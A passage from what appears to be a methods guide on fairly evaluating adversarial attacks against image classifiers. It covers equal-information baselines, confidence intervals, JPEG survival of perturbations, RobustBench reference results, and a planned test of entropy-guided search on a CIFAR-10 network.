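The same attack could also score very differently depending on the software. Under L1, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in its original code and 26% in another library. The library version used five random starts by default instead of one, and ran out of passes before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet under L∞, two versions of Auto-PGD scored 97% and 39.1%, perhaps because the higher-scoring one used the DLR loss and the other used cross-entropy. A tester who compares entropy with the margin should therefore run both in the same program, because the software could easily affect the score more than the criterion does.

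### Equal information and equal effort

Comparing a new attack with one that has less information can make the new attack look stronger than it is. For example, the ODS attacks use gradients from surrogate networks, while Square Attack uses none. Suya and colleagues used a simple method to give Square Attack the same four surrogates. They first made adversarial examples on the surrogates, then ran Square Attack only on the images for which none of these examples fooled the target.

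| Attack | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack alone | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS with a gradient-estimating attack | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Surrogate examples first, then Square Attack | 100% | 117 |

The ODS attack beat the baseline that had no surrogates, but needed more than ten times as many queries as the one that did.

The comparison should also include attacks that use less information. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to a classifier that reveals only its top label and that label's score. In targeted tests with up to 100,000 queries, an attack that used only the label mostly did better. An entropy-guided search needs the scores of all classes, so its natural baselines are Square Attack with the margin and HopSkipJump with labels alone. If the search can't beat them, it isn't making good use of the extra information.

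Equal effort can mean equal queries or equal computing time. The number of queries matters when the target is a paid service, but time matters more when the tester owns the network or uses transfer attacks, which are computed on a surrogate. In tests by Suya and colleagues, one transfer attack looked slightly worse than another after equal numbers of iterations but better after equal time, because each of its iterations took about half as long.

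They also recommend harder tests, such as small budgets, targeted attacks and networks trained to resist attacks. When every method succeeds on nearly 100% of the images, differences between them are hard to see.

### How much a result depends on chance

HEIS left ResNet50 with 22% accuracy at ε = 0.4, measured on 100 images. Another 100 images would probably have given a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true accuracies that are reasonably consistent with the result. For an observed share p of n images, a good formula is

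( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

with z = 1.96. These are the intervals for an observed accuracy of 22%:

| Images | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 100 | 15% to 31% |
| 1,000 | 19.5% to 24.7% |
| 10,000 | 21.2% to 22.8% |

A thousand images are enough for most purposes. Zheng and colleagues drew five sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, one image per class, and found that the success rate and average number of queries varied little between sets. Results for individual images varied widely, and some images were hard for every attack, so attacks being compared should run on the same images. Otherwise, one may get an easier set.

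Testing both attacks on the same images also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, the first attack succeeds on 40 where the second fails, and the second succeeds on 20 where the first fails. The difference is two percentage points, with a standard error of about √(40 + 20)/1,000, or 0.8 points. The 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points, so the first attack is probably better. If the attacks had used separate sets of 1,000 images and each had succeeded about 40% of the time, the standard error would have been 2.2 points, and the same difference could easily have been due to chance.

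These intervals account for the choice of images but not for the randomness of the attack, so the tester should repeat the attack with different random seeds. To compare two search methods, the tester should average the success rates across runs, since this shows how well a typical run does. To estimate how robust the network is, the tester should take the network's worst result on each image, as with restarts, and state the total number of queries.

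If an attack fails on an image in one run, it will often fail on that image in the next, so three runs on 1,000 images do not give 3,000 independent results. The tester should average the runs for each image first and then calculate the confidence interval over the 1,000 images.

### Success outside the laboratory

A perturbation that fools a network in memory may no longer work after the image is uploaded to a real service. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, tested this with JPEG compression. They made 150 adversarial examples with each of four score-based attacks, including Square Attack and a new one called ECLIPSE, which estimates gradients from scores and blurs them before each step. Every attack tried to make the network classify a cat as a dog, with an L∞ budget of 0.1.

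The reported rates at which adversarial success survived compression, 89% for ECLIPSE and 27% for Square Attack, are the shares of examples that lost less than 0.3 in confidence. ECLIPSE stops when confidence in the target class passes 0.5, so an example that loses 0.29 may no longer have the target label. A stricter reported measure counts only examples that lost less than 0.05. By that measure, 28 of the 150 ECLIPSE examples survived (18.7%), compared with 23 for Square Attack (15.3%). A gap of five images could easily be chance, and more than four fifths of the examples failed for each attack. An evaluation concerned with uploaded images should compress the examples before counting successes.

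The same study shows again that the L∞ norm is a poor measure of visibility. In it, 127 people rated how altered images looked after attacks with a budget of 0.05. For a version of SimBA that adds wave patterns, 82% of the ratings were "not altered" or "slightly visible", compared with only 9% for Square Attack.

The query limit should also allow for deployed systems that detect long runs of similar queries.

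### Published results as a reference

A tester can check an attack against a network whose robustness others have already measured. RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 8/255 and offers many of them for download. If the tester's gradient attack leaves such a network with much higher accuracy than the leaderboard lists, the attack probably has a fault.

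The leaderboard's figures are still upper bounds. In April 2026, the RobustBench table for CIFAR-100 listed the best known robust accuracy next to each AutoAttack result and had a column to flag evaluations that might be unreliable. The first-place network had 42.67% accuracy under AutoAttack and 42.66% under the strongest known attack. The second-place network had 44.78% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but Auto-PGD combined with BPDA reduced it to 42.25%. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, can therefore rank two networks in the wrong order.

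### A fair test of entropy guidance

The following plan uses one publicly available network to test whether entropy is a good guide for a search. RobustBench lists the network as Carmon2019Unlabeled, with a clean accuracy of 89.69% and a robust accuracy of 59.53% at ε = 8/255. AutoAttack therefore fools it on about 300 of every 1,000 test images, which is enough to compare attacks without every attack reaching 100% success.

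| Setting | Choice |
|---|---|
| Images | The first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, less those the network misclassifies, which leaves about 897 |
| Budgets | L∞ with ε = 8/255 as the main test, then 16/255 and 0.2 |
| Searches | Square Attack, and the HEIS loop without noisy copies |
| Criteria | Higher entropy, lower margin, or random choice |
| Queries | Up to 10,000 per image and run, with successes also counted at 1,000 |
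| Runs | Three random seeds |
| Reference | AutoAttack at each budget |

Combining two searches with three criteria gives six arms. Each arm checks the predicted label at every query and stops at the first wrong prediction. In the random arms, the search ignores the scores but accepts new candidates as often as the corresponding entropy arm does. The HEIS loop compares ten candidates per step. Its noise is a third of the perturbation budget so that clipping doesn't erase earlier progress.

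All three arms of a search use the same seeds, so in Square Attack they share the initial stripes and the positions of the squares. If the stripes alone fool the classifier, the image counts as a tie.

The six arms need at most about 161 million queries per budget, or 484 million in total, and arms that succeed early need fewer. At 5,000 images a second, the tester's computer would take a little over a day to run all 484 million.

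The main result should be a single comparison chosen in advance, the difference between the entropy and margin arms of Square Attack at 8/255 after 10,000 queries. The plan allows 12 comparisons between entropy and other criteria (two searches, three budgets and two other criteria). If entropy made no difference and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 95% level.

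If the two arms disagree on 6% of the images, a difference of about 1.6 points is enough for the interval to exclude zero. A reasonable threshold for a useful advantage is two points, or 18 images.

Entropy would pass the test if its fooling rate were at least two percentage points higher than the margin's and the interval for the difference lay above zero. The case would be stronger if the HEIS loop gave the same result. If entropy did better than random choice but worse than the margin, it would contain useful information about where errors lie, but an attacker with access to scores would have no reason to prefer it. If it did no better than random choice, selecting by entropy would add nothing.

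The runs at ε = 0.2 test whether selection or noise lowers accuracy at the budget in DeRidder's abstract. For these runs, the tester should also let the HEIS arms run for 100 steps without stopping early and classify only the final images, as DeRidder did. If the entropy and random arms end with about the same accuracy and amount of noise, noise is the better explanation, at least for this network.

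Entropy could do worse than the margin in the main comparison and still be useful if it succeeds on images where the margin fails. The tester can check this without extra runs because each criterion is already run with three seeds. The tester counts the images on which at least one of two margin runs succeeds, then the images on which at least one of a margin run and an entropy run succeeds. Both pairs have the same query limit. If the mixed pair succeeds on more images, entropy is worth including in a set of attacks even though it is weaker on its own.
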